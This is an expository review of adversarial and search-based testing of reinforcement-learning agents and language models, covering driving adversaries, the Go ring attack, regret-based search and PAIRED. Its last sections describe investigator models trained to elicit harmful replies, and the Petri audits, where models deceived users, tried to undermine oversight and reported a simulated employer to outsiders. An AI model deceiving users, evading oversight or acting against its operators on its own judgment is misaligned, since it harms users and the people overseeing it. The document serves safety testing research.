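In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020), the adversary drives the car in front and the tested network follows it, aiming to stay two seconds behind. This setup avoids most disputes about blame because the follower is responsible for keeping a safe distance.

Every 40 milliseconds, the adversary observes the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed and the time gap, then sets its own acceleration. Its reward is 1 divided by the time gap in seconds, capped at 100, so it earns more as the follower gets closer. The reward has no likelihood term, so the driving is not necessarily common, but limits on speed and acceleration (between −6 and 2 m/s²) keep it physically plausible.

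The researchers tested two networks, one trained to imitate a driver and one trained by reinforcement learning. For each speed range, they trained five adversaries for 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes. The table gives the average number of collisions per adversary.

| Speed range of the car ahead | Imitation network | Reinforcement learning network |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 487 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 800 | 0 |
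| 17–35 m/s | 315 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644 | 2 |

Neither network crashed in earlier ten-hour tests with manually designed manoeuvres. The imitation network looked safer in those tests because it always stayed at least 1.7 seconds behind the car ahead, while the other came within 1.1 seconds. Against the adversary, the imitation network looked less safe because it keeps accelerating whenever the gap exceeds two seconds, even if the car ahead is already braking.

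Kuutti and colleagues present this as an advantage over manual testing, but the amounts of testing were very unequal. Ten hours allows 120 full episodes, while the adversaries needed 245 to 1,031 episodes on average to cause their first collision with the imitation network. A random driver with the same limits and the same number of episodes would have been a better comparison.

Each adversary settled on one way of causing crashes. One repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was accelerating hard towards it, then braked as hard as it could. Another slowed both cars to a low speed, accelerated away, and braked while the follower was catching up. Reinforcement learning encourages this because an adversary that has found a reliable way to earn reward tends to repeat it instead of trying others. Training several adversaries from different random starts, as Kuutti and colleagues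 did, reveals more kinds of failure but multiplies the computation needed.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any human. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so one might expect it to have encountered and corrected its worst mistakes.

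Wang and colleagues trained opponents that can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Training differed from KataGo's own in three ways:

- The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
- When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
- It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose, much as the AVF learns from the failures of weaker agents.

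The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo by tricking it into passing too early. KataGo was playing without search, choosing moves directly from its network. Training the opponent took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. A rule against premature passing stopped the trick, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second opponent against the version with the rule, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training took. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo playing with 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much the program searches before it plays. Even with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

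Both opponents lose to human amateurs, so they don't beat KataGo through strong play. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, so a tester who used that estimate as a graded score would usually have seen no warning until then.

The wins also show that a likelihood model can mislead once people know about a failure and have a reason to cause it, because the failure's frequency in ordinary use is then a poor guide to the risk. Nobody is known to have exploited the ring weakness before these wins, despite KataGo having been out for years, so a model of ordinary games would have given it a very low probability. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

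### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The second opponent's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a later version with modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the new versions, and it used a slightly different ring attack to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

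*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences more thoroughly by training new opponents against each. The first was KataGo's continued training on attack positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network.

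| Defence | Opponent's method | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
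| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift method, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't make the recapture it needs because the rules forbid it. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but it was much weaker against deeper search, so the defence had some effect.

The defended programs usually beat the attacks they had trained against but lost to new variations that look almost the same to a person. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources but doesn't generalise. The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with the same blind spots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates don't carry over to other tasks.

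### Starting from a dangerous moment

A tester does not need to train an adversary if they can put the agent directly into a difficult situation. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) find such situations with a search that chooses the actions instead of the agent. The search tries actions from the start of the task and, whenever it reaches a failure, goes back to an earlier state and tries a different action. Once it completes the task, Tappler and colleagues use the term "boundary states" for the states it had to go back to, where a wrong action leads to failure.

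The tester replays the recorded actions to a point at or just before a boundary state, then lets the agent take over. In the experiments, which used the platform game Super Mario Bros., this might be the moment before a jump over a gap. The agent doesn't have to get there by itself, so the test reaches late or rare situations without running thousands of complete episodes. The search also doesn't depend on the agent, so developers can reuse the same boundary states after retraining it. But a good agent might never have entered some of these situations, and a failure there may have little bearing on deployment. Experts can also supply the dangerous moments. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) applies this idea to adaptive stress testing.

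STARLA, which Zolfagharian and colleagues introduced in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, evolves whole episodes with a genetic algorithm. It groups similar states and trains a classifier to predict from these groups whether an episode contains a fault. If two episodes pass through similar states, STARLA can join the beginning of one to the end of the other. It can also alter a state partway through an episode and let the agent continue from there. The search favours episodes with low reward, a high predicted chance of a fault, and moments when the agent has little preference between its actions.

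Zolfagharian and colleagues report that STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing. However, the agent might never produce an episode made by joining others at similar states, because those states aren't identical. Searches over starting configurations avoid this risk. A tester should therefore replay each suspected failure from a valid start before reporting it.

### The cost of more freedom

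Every additional participant multiplies the adversary's choices. With four other cars and seven possible disturbances for each, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had 2,401 combinations per step. They cut this to 28 by letting the adversary disturb only one car at a time, so the search misses any failure that needs two drivers to do something unusual at the same moment.

An adversary also learns the weaknesses of one particular agent. In Go, an adversary trained against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later versions, and the one that beat the latest version did poorly against the early one. Developers who change their agent therefore have to train the adversary again. Retraining the adversary to restore the ring attack on KataGo took the equivalent of about 1,155 days on one V100 graphics chip, roughly half as much computing as the original attack. In the nine-round defence, training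 the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

Lee and colleagues offer a more focused search for testing a new version of an agent. They run two simulators from the same seeds, one with the new system and one with the old, and reward the adversary for making only the new one fail. When they compared ACAS X with its predecessor TCAS, the search found collisions that occurred only with ACAS X for 10 of 2,700 starting situations. With the roles reversed, it found collisions that occurred only with TCAS for 22. ACAS X was safer overall, but the search identified situations in which replacing TCAS would increase the danger, such as some encounters between aircraft climbing or descending very fast.

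## Judging a failure, repairing the agent, and reading a search that finds nothing

A successful search gives the tester a list of episodes in which the agent failed. Some of these failures show a fault that developers should repair, while others come from bad luck, an impossible task or a situation that will never arise. The tester has to separate the two kinds before anyone changes the agent, and the easiest check is to run the agent again.

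### Does the failure recur?

The tester reruns the configuration with new random seeds, because a search selects extreme scores and some of those are due to chance. If the agent's failure rate there, f(x), is 10%, thirty reruns have a 96% chance of producing at least one more failure. If all thirty pass, f(x) is probably below 10%. The tester should still keep a record of the original failure, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes on ordinary tracks may do more harm than one that always fails on a track it will never encounter in deployment.

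Episodes that a search has assembled from separate pieces need a stricter check. STARLA, the genetic search from *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replays each suspected failure from its first state and compares the agent's actions with the recorded ones. When the agent acts differently, STARLA shows it the recorded state in place of the one it reached. If the agent still chooses a different action, STARLA discards the episode. An episode can pass this check even though the agent would never have gone through it without these substitutions, so the tester should also replay it without them.

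### Could another agent have succeeded?

Failing a test reveals something about an agent only if some agent could have passed it. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that when chance plays no part, one safe run by any policy proves that a configuration is feasible. A failed run doesn't settle the question, because the policy may have been poor. Testers therefore have good reason to record every success by earlier versions of the agent, by rival agents or by people.

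*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) scores the difficulty of each candidate test by running several policies on it. The score is the share of policies that fail, or zero if all of them fail. With five policies, a test that four fail scores 0.8, and a test that all five fail is removed. This rule removes impossible tests, but it also removes solvable ones that all five policies happen to fail.

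Each test fixes its random events, so a policy may succeed by luck. Suppose even the best policy succeeds only 20% of the time in some configuration. If five policies that good each try it once with different random events, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes. Judging the tested agent fairly requires comparing its success rate with theirs over many episodes.

### Can it happen in use?

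When a configuration consists of continuous numbers, the chance of meeting exactly that configuration is zero, so the tester needs to know how far the failure extends around it. If the agent crashes on a 12-metre bend, the tester can run it on a hundred slightly different tracks to see whether it crashes on every bend between 9 and 14 metres or only within a few centimetres of 12. The tester can then estimate from P_X how often ordinary testing would draw a track from that region. A low probability is a reason to ignore the failure only if P_X describes deployment well and nobody stands to gain from causing it.

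### Does it survive simplification?

If the agent still fails after the tester has removed most of the obstacles, as the maze agents did, the difficulty of the environment is a poor explanation for the failure. Simplifying the environment can also show that a failure was avoidable, without using a second agent. *Gimitest* (2026) applies this idea to Cart Pole. It counts a bug when the agent balances the pole from one starting state but drops it from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright. The test found more than 100 such bugs in one trained agent.

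*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the search for avoidable failures the bug confirmation problem. The tester has to supply the rule for making a state easier, and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists this as one of the method's limits because each environment needs its own rule. A rule that seems sensible can also be wrong. For example, if a pole leans left but is swinging right, starting it closer to upright makes it pass the vertical faster, so it may be harder to catch.

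### Searching for regret

The checks above come after the search, but a search that minimises reward may leave nothing worth checking, because impossible environments have the lowest reward. In an example from So and colleagues, an adversary combines an extreme snowstorm with a high starting speed. Every driver loses control, so the result doesn't distinguish a good driver from a bad one.

Regret corrects for this by comparing the agent with the best policy for the same environment:

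Regret(π, x) = max J(π′, x) − J(π, x),

where π is the tested agent, J is expected reward and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Take two mazes. In maze A, a wall seals off the goal. Maze B has a short route, but the agent finds the goal only one time in five.

| | Maze A | Maze B |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy's expected reward | 0 | 0.95 |
| Tested agent's expected reward | 0 | 0.19 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.76 |

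A search for the lowest reward returns A, while a search for the highest regret returns B, where the agent has a fault that developers can study.

Regret also counts wasted time, so a search for high regret can rank a slow success above a failure. In the 16 × 16 grid mazes, success earns between 0.1 and almost 1, depending on speed, and failure earns 0. An agent that takes all 648 allowed steps to reach the goal in a maze with a 32-step route has a regret of 0.86. If it never reaches the goal in a maze with a 150-step route, its regret is only 0.79, so the search ranks the failure lower. This can't happen if the scores of successes differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* uses this condition, along with a similar one for failures, to prove that an agent with the lowest possible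 worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so. A tester can meet both conditions by scoring every success as 1 and every failure as 0.

### Estimating regret without the best policy

The best policy is usually unknown. PAIRED, the training method that the same paper introduced in 2020, uses a second agent in its place. The agent in training is the protagonist, the second agent is the antagonist, and an adversary builds the environments. Each round goes like this:

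1. The adversary builds an environment.
2. Both agents play several episodes in it.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

In an impossible maze, the protagonist and the antagonist both score zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building one. Its reward is highest for the easiest environment that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't, because the antagonist scores higher when it finishes sooner. A tester could use the same scheme with the finished agent as a fixed protagonist, training only the antagonist and the adversary.

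The estimated regret can be too high or too low. If success in a maze is pure luck and both agents succeed half the time, the antagonist has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four episodes. The estimated regret then averages 0.44, although neither agent is better. Comparing the agents' averages on new episodes would remove this error. An estimate that is too low is harder to correct. If both agents fail, the estimate is zero even when the maze is solvable. In the experiments by Ruderman and colleagues, failures carried over between agents with different architectures, so an antagonist with similar training might fail in the mazes the tester is looking for.

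PAIRED helped as a training method. Its agents solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary that minimised reward and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other agents in none. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later changed PAIRED's training so that it performed comparably to newer methods, which store high-regret environments and reuse them.

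Some newer methods estimate regret without an antagonist, by subtracting the agent's current score in an environment from the highest score any version of the agent has achieved there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes wrong regret estimates as a fundamental challenge, partly because they can draw attention to environments where the agent does badly by chance. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging environments, and propose a new one that performed better in their experiments.

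### Regret and the wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show how much depends on the estimate. They study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. In one of their tasks, a mouse looks for cheese that is almost always in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that has learned to go to that corner scores well only when the cheese is there.

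A maze is revealing if the two goals lead to different behaviour in it. For rewards scaled between 0 and 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can come within ε of the best average reward and still pursue the wrong goal in deployment if revealing mazes make up at most a share ε of training. A policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret can't fail this way. It comes within ε of the best possible reward for any mixture of mazes from the same space, assuming it can see the whole maze.

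The experiments used three tasks and varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on random mazes taught agents the wrong goal until revealing mazes made up about 10% of the total in two tasks and about 1% in the third. In the corner task, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%. The most flexible of these methods, ACCEL, edits high-regret mazes to make more of them. When a graph algorithm supplied the exact best score for each maze, agents trained with ACCEL learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share above zero.

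ACCEL did worse than random training in one task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, when regret was estimated from the highest score so far instead of the exact best score. Good scores were rare in that task, so the regret estimates were too low. Suppose a maze has three chests, each worth one point, and no version of the agent has ever opened more than one. If the current agent also opens one, the estimated regret is 0, but the true regret is 2. A tester who relies on past scores will overlook failures in tasks that no version of the agent has done well.

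Exact regret is also flawed, because the best policy for a single maze can use information that the agent lacks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. Finding the goal earns 1 and missing it earns −1. An agent that guesses averages 0, so its regret is 1 in both mazes, and training can't reduce it. If the search also includes ordinary mazes with a maximum regret of 0.9, it keeps returning to the T-mazes. A tester can avoid this by comparing the agent with a policy that receives the same observations and doesn't know which maze it is in.

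### Training on the failures

Once the tester has confirmed a fault, the developers can continue training the agent with the failing configurations, or similar ones, included. Training on tracks with sharper turns than those in P_X cut the failure probability of Uesato and colleagues' driving agent about 20-fold. The median agent crashed once in 1,000 episodes, so without the sharper turns it would have crashed about once in 50.

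The researchers designed those tracks by hand before any search, so the result doesn't measure the effect of training on failures found by a search. The improved agents were also still unsafe, as the AVF search needed a median of five episodes to make them crash.

Passing the old tests after retraining is weak evidence that the agent is fixed, because it has now practised on them. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments with humanoid agents, replaying training failures took a median of 10,000 episodes to produce a new fall, while the AVF search took 33. One agent passed every test on its list of training failures. The developers therefore need to run a new search, with a predictor trained on the new log.

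The old failures are still worth running as regression tests to check that a repair has lasted. *ActiveSaddler* (2026), a study of the software around language-model agents, describes how later updates undid a repair. The program didn't rerun the affected test for more than ten rounds, so it had no current evidence about whether the repair still worked. During training, So and colleagues guard against such losses by returning to conditions that the agent once survived but now handles badly.

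### Does a repair generalise?

Recent evidence is mixed. For example, the Go program that went through nine rounds of defence resisted the attacks it had seen, but Tseng and colleagues showed that a new attack still worked. Some of the evidence also comes from systems that aren't reinforcement learning agents.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examined programs that coding agents repaired after a change in the programs' environment. In the Atari game Seaquest, three changes caused 102 of the 107 failures. Under those three, the programs kept 1%, 2% and 14% of their original performance before repair, and at least 68%, 94% and 73% after it. But in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the repaired programs did about as well under other changes as they had before repair (48% against 47%). Repairs by the coding agent Codex seldom harmed the original behaviour, while repairs by open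 models often did.

The cheese experiments are more encouraging. Agents that trained on more of the revealing mazes learned the right goal and also went to the cheese in newly generated mazes. Training on sharper turns had a similarly broad effect on the driving agent. In both cases the researchers changed a whole class of training environments, whereas the Go defenders practised against particular attacks. This suggests training on the whole class of environments a failure belongs to, though the tasks differ too much to prove that the broader training made the difference.

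Developers can measure generalisation by keeping some failures out of training. Given 40 failing tracks with tight bends, they might train on 30 and test on the other 10. If the agent passes the 30 and fails the 10, it has learned those tracks rather than how to handle tight bends. Passing the 10 shows that the repair covers tight bends, but developers need another search to find out whether the agent now fails somewhere else. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) uses a similar test for robot control, requiring a repair program to work on a few representative failures before the system tries it on more starting states from the same group.

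### When the search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because the agent is safe or because the search is weak. Kohli and colleagues recall that many image classifiers looked robust against weak attacks but classified almost no images correctly against stronger ones.

An empty search is more reassuring when the search method is more likely to find a fault that exists. Suppose half of all agents have a serious fault. If a search finds 90% of such faults, an agent that passes it still has a 9% chance of being faulty. If the search finds only 20%, the chance is 44%. We can't tell which case applies from the number of episodes alone. A thousand tests chosen by a search don't bound the failure probability p, because they may all come from one harmless region.

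A tester can measure a search by planting faults and counting how many it finds. For example, a small program wrapped around the agent can force full throttle on left-hand bends tighter than 12 metres. If the search finds all of 20 planted faults, the tester can be 95% confident that the search misses fewer than 14% of faults like those. Real faults may be quite different, as Meyer objected. Saved versions of the agent with known, rare failures make a more realistic test. Planted faults are still useful for testing an AVF because they don't appear in the training log, so they resemble a weakness that arose too late for the predictor to learn about.

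The code that decides whether an episode failed also needs testing, because a broken checker can make any search report no failures. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planted seven kinds of defect, one at a time, in the scoring code of a benchmark for language-model agents to see whether a set of checks would catch them. One was a real bug that had since been fixed in that code.

Running several searches helps if they miss different faults. Two searches that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 4% if their misses were independent. But an AVF and a surrogate trained on the same log are likely to miss the same faults, so pairing one of them with a search that uses no log helps more. Some of the budget should also go to random tests from P_X, because only those give the 3/n bound.

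### Proof instead of search

Formal verification can show that no failure exists, which no amount of testing can do. One method that Kohli and colleagues describe starts with a range for each input and calculates the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. If the final range contains no violation, the network can't produce one for any inputs within the starting ranges.

The calculated range can be too wide, however. Suppose two units in a network both output x, and a third subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. If the method uses only the fact that each unit lies between 0 and 1, it calculates a range of −1 to 1 for the result. Anything the method proves is still true, but the extra width may prevent it from proving other true claims. With an agent, the range of actions at one step also widens the range of situations at the next, and an episode may last hundreds of steps.

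A model checker can examine every state of a small environment with exact rules. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses one to determine exactly which states are unsafe and which decisions lead to a dead end. A model checker can also analyse a fixed policy this way, which in a small maze would give the tester the agent's true failure probability and true regret. One 16 × 16 maze has about 1,000 combinations of position and direction, which a computer can easily check if the agent has no memory. But there are more than 10^77 such mazes, and a proof covers only the ones the checker has examined. The humanoid observes 67 numbers, and even with only ten possible values each, they would make 10^67 combinations, too many to examine one by one.

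### From the simulator to the world

Failure counts, bounds and proofs obtained in a simulator hold only for that simulator. If an agent passes 300,000 random simulated episodes, its simulated failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Suppose that one real trip in 1,000 meets standing water, which the simulator leaves out, and that the agent crashes on 10% of those trips. Water alone causes a crash once in 10,000 trips, which is ten times the bound, and more simulated episodes can't reveal it.

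A simulator can also produce failures that wouldn't happen in reality. If the simulated tyres grip less than real ones, the search will find crashes that wouldn't happen on a road, and training on them may teach the agent to handle the simulated car rather than the real one. Regret-based training also depends on its training environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train before deployment in situations that reveal the difference between the goals, and that the reward there is reliable. They note that other methods may be necessary if no such situation is available.

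Physical tests can correct some of the errors that come from relying on a simulator. Uesato and colleagues designed their method for cases where running the agent is expensive. A tester could therefore use simulated failures to choose the physical runs. If the tester also weights the real outcomes by importance sampling, simulator errors make the estimated failure rate less precise but don't bias it, provided every configuration has some chance of selection and P_X matches real use. The estimate for the 2018 humanoid still took 15,000 episodes, which would be a lot for a physical robot. A smaller experiment would repeat 50 simulated failures and 50 simulated passes on the real machine. If the outcomes often disagree, the developers should correct the simulator before they retrain the agent.

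## Applying the search to language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text and can act through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Developers first train the underlying network to predict text, then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. Most of the definitions for simulated robots still apply. The configuration x is everything the tester sets up before the agent starts: the agent's instructions, the user's message, the files the agent can open and the results its tools will return. Z is mostly the random choice of each word. An episode may be a single answer or hundreds of tool calls.

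Text is harder to search than the 12 numbers that describe a race track, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. Testers therefore usually have another language model write the configurations. For example, *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) describes a generator that creates a conflict between efficiency and safety, then writes the logs, emails and code that the agent will find. Testers usually also use a language model to judge whether the agent failed, since no simple program can detect whether an answer deceived the user.

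### An investigator trained on a score

A tester with access to a language model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of any particular reply by multiplying the probabilities of its words. This largely solves the problem of flat scores. If a new prompt raises the chance of a harmful reply from one in a billion to one in a million, the tester can see the improvement, although neither prompt would produce the reply in a normal test.

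Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, used this score to train an investigator, a language model that receives an unwanted reply y and writes prompts likely to produce it. Their main target was Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. The training goes like this:

1. Collect ordinary prompts, record the target's replies, and train the investigator to work backwards from reply to prompt.
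2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each unwanted reply. Compare them in pairs, and train it to prefer the prompt that makes the reply more likely.
3. Repeat step 2, but lower the score of prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would probably have written.

Without step 3, some investigators mostly asked the target to repeat a given sentence. This works when the sentence is harmless, but it reveals little. The penalty has the same purpose as the distance objective in INDAGO-NEXUS.

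The training also rewards variety and penalises unnatural text. With both weights set to 1, an ideal investigator would draw prompts in proportion to p(x)·p(y|x), where p(x) is the probability the target model assigns to the prompt. This is the f·p_X rule from risk estimation, except that the target model's distribution over ordinary text replaces the distribution of real user messages.

Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate on a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, against the 8B model and 98% against the larger Llama-3.3 70B. In a separate test, the investigator got the target model to state falsehoods in 85% of cases. The main comparisons are with GCG, an earlier automated prompt-search method, and with investigators that had completed fewer training stages. They don't show how many random or fixed prompts a tester would need for the same result, and the success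 rates don't measure how often users would send such prompts.

### Scenarios that unfold over a conversation

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tests models over whole conversations. A person writes a seed instruction describing a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the tools and their outputs as the conversation proceeds. It can return to an earlier point and try something else, as tree search does with random seeds. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 scales, including deception of the user.

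The first trial covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores per tested model. The auditors drew out deception, cooperation with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight. The trial compared the tested models with each other but didn't compare the auditors with random or fixed prompts, so it doesn't show how much the auditors' adaptive questioning helped. The seed instructions also limit the search, because the models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

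Anthropic also used a version of the simplification check. Some models tried to report their simulated employer to outsiders for wrongdoing. The researchers then removed the wrongdoing, and in one scenario the company released only clean water into the ocean. The models still sometimes reported it, so the way the story was told seems to explain part of the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seed instructions to 181. It advises testers to try drafts on older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This is a manual version of learning from weaker agents. If the older model never misbehaves in a scenario, the scenario may not provide a real opportunity to misbehave, and a newer model's pass would be weak evidence that it behaves well.

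Researchers have also started to test these searches on models with deliberately planted faults. In *AuditBench* (2026), an investigator agent examines models with known hidden behaviours, running 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-deployment audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, which is an easier test than covert sabotage would be.

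### When the judge is wrong

A model judge makes mistakes far more often than a wall sensor in a driving simulator, and its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 10 of 10,000 conversations, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It will flag about 109 conversations, of which only 9 are real failures, so the apparent failure rate will be about 11 times the true one.

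If the tester knows the judge's catch rate s and false-alarm rate a, the true rate follows from the flagged share r:

p = (r − a) / (s − a).

In the example, this gives (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.1%, which is correct. But if the tester believed the false-alarm rate was 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall below zero. Reading all 109 flagged conversations is safer. It finds the nine real failures, though not the one the judge missed among the other 9,891.

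A search that maximises a judge's score tends to find conversations that the judge scores wrongly, just as hill climbing on a surrogate tends to find inputs where the surrogate is wrong. Li and colleagues train one version of their investigator on a model judge's score, which creates this risk. A tester can reduce it by having people, or a judge that wasn't used in the search, check the results.

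In the first Petri trial, when a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. One judge, o4-mini, mostly gave the lowest or highest score. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did. Anthropic later used judges from three companies, which helps against favouritism but not against mistakes the judges share.

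The definition of failure also affects the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The first counts only harmful replies, the second adds replies that fail to refuse, and the third adds gibberish. The ratio between two models' failure rates changed with the definition.

### Forecasting from the worst few queries

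A model that answers a billion queries will meet many that no test included. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst of them from 100 to 1,000 test queries. For each query they measure the probability of the unwanted behaviour, which is f(x) in the notation used here, and they study how its highest values grow with the number of queries:

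1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln f).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there, converted back to a probability, is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It implies that −ln f for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically produces the behaviour once in 100 million replies, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. Halving it again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of one in 100 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 10 for the worst of 100,000. A test that ran each of 1,000 queries once would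 almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

The main experiment used requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each substance. A second experiment tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The comparison method fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

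| Forecast | Top-ten line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

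Jones and colleagues call the forecasts high-quality, and 72% of those for the worst dangerous query were within a factor of ten. But if the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors stayed below 0.02.

The study didn't compare the method with random testing, which would give a much looser answer from the same sample. By the 3/n bound, 1,000 queries without a failure are still consistent with up to 300 failures in 100,000. The forecast is more specific because it assumes that the trend continues. If one query in 1,000 belongs to a dangerous kind unlike the rest, 37% of 1,000-query samples will contain none of that kind, and the forecast will extend a harmless trend. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same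 distribution as the test queries, which wouldn't be true if an attacker adapted to the model.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that the same method's forecast from a few tasks matches the worst case in a larger set. This makes the forecast more useful but doesn't by itself make the agent safer.

Importance sampling applies directly to a single query with a very small f(x). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws replies from a second model as the proposal distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this kind of approach as substantially more efficient than direct sampling. Long replies are difficult to handle because the weight is again a product with one factor per word.

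Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method, which is similar to multilevel splitting, pauses at intervals and shifts the remaining samples towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report that it was more efficient and reliable than direct Monte Carlo on safety-related tasks.

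### Random testing with real conversations

Developers of widely used models have a record of millions of real configurations, which few robot testers have. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This is random testing, with P_X taken from actual use. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

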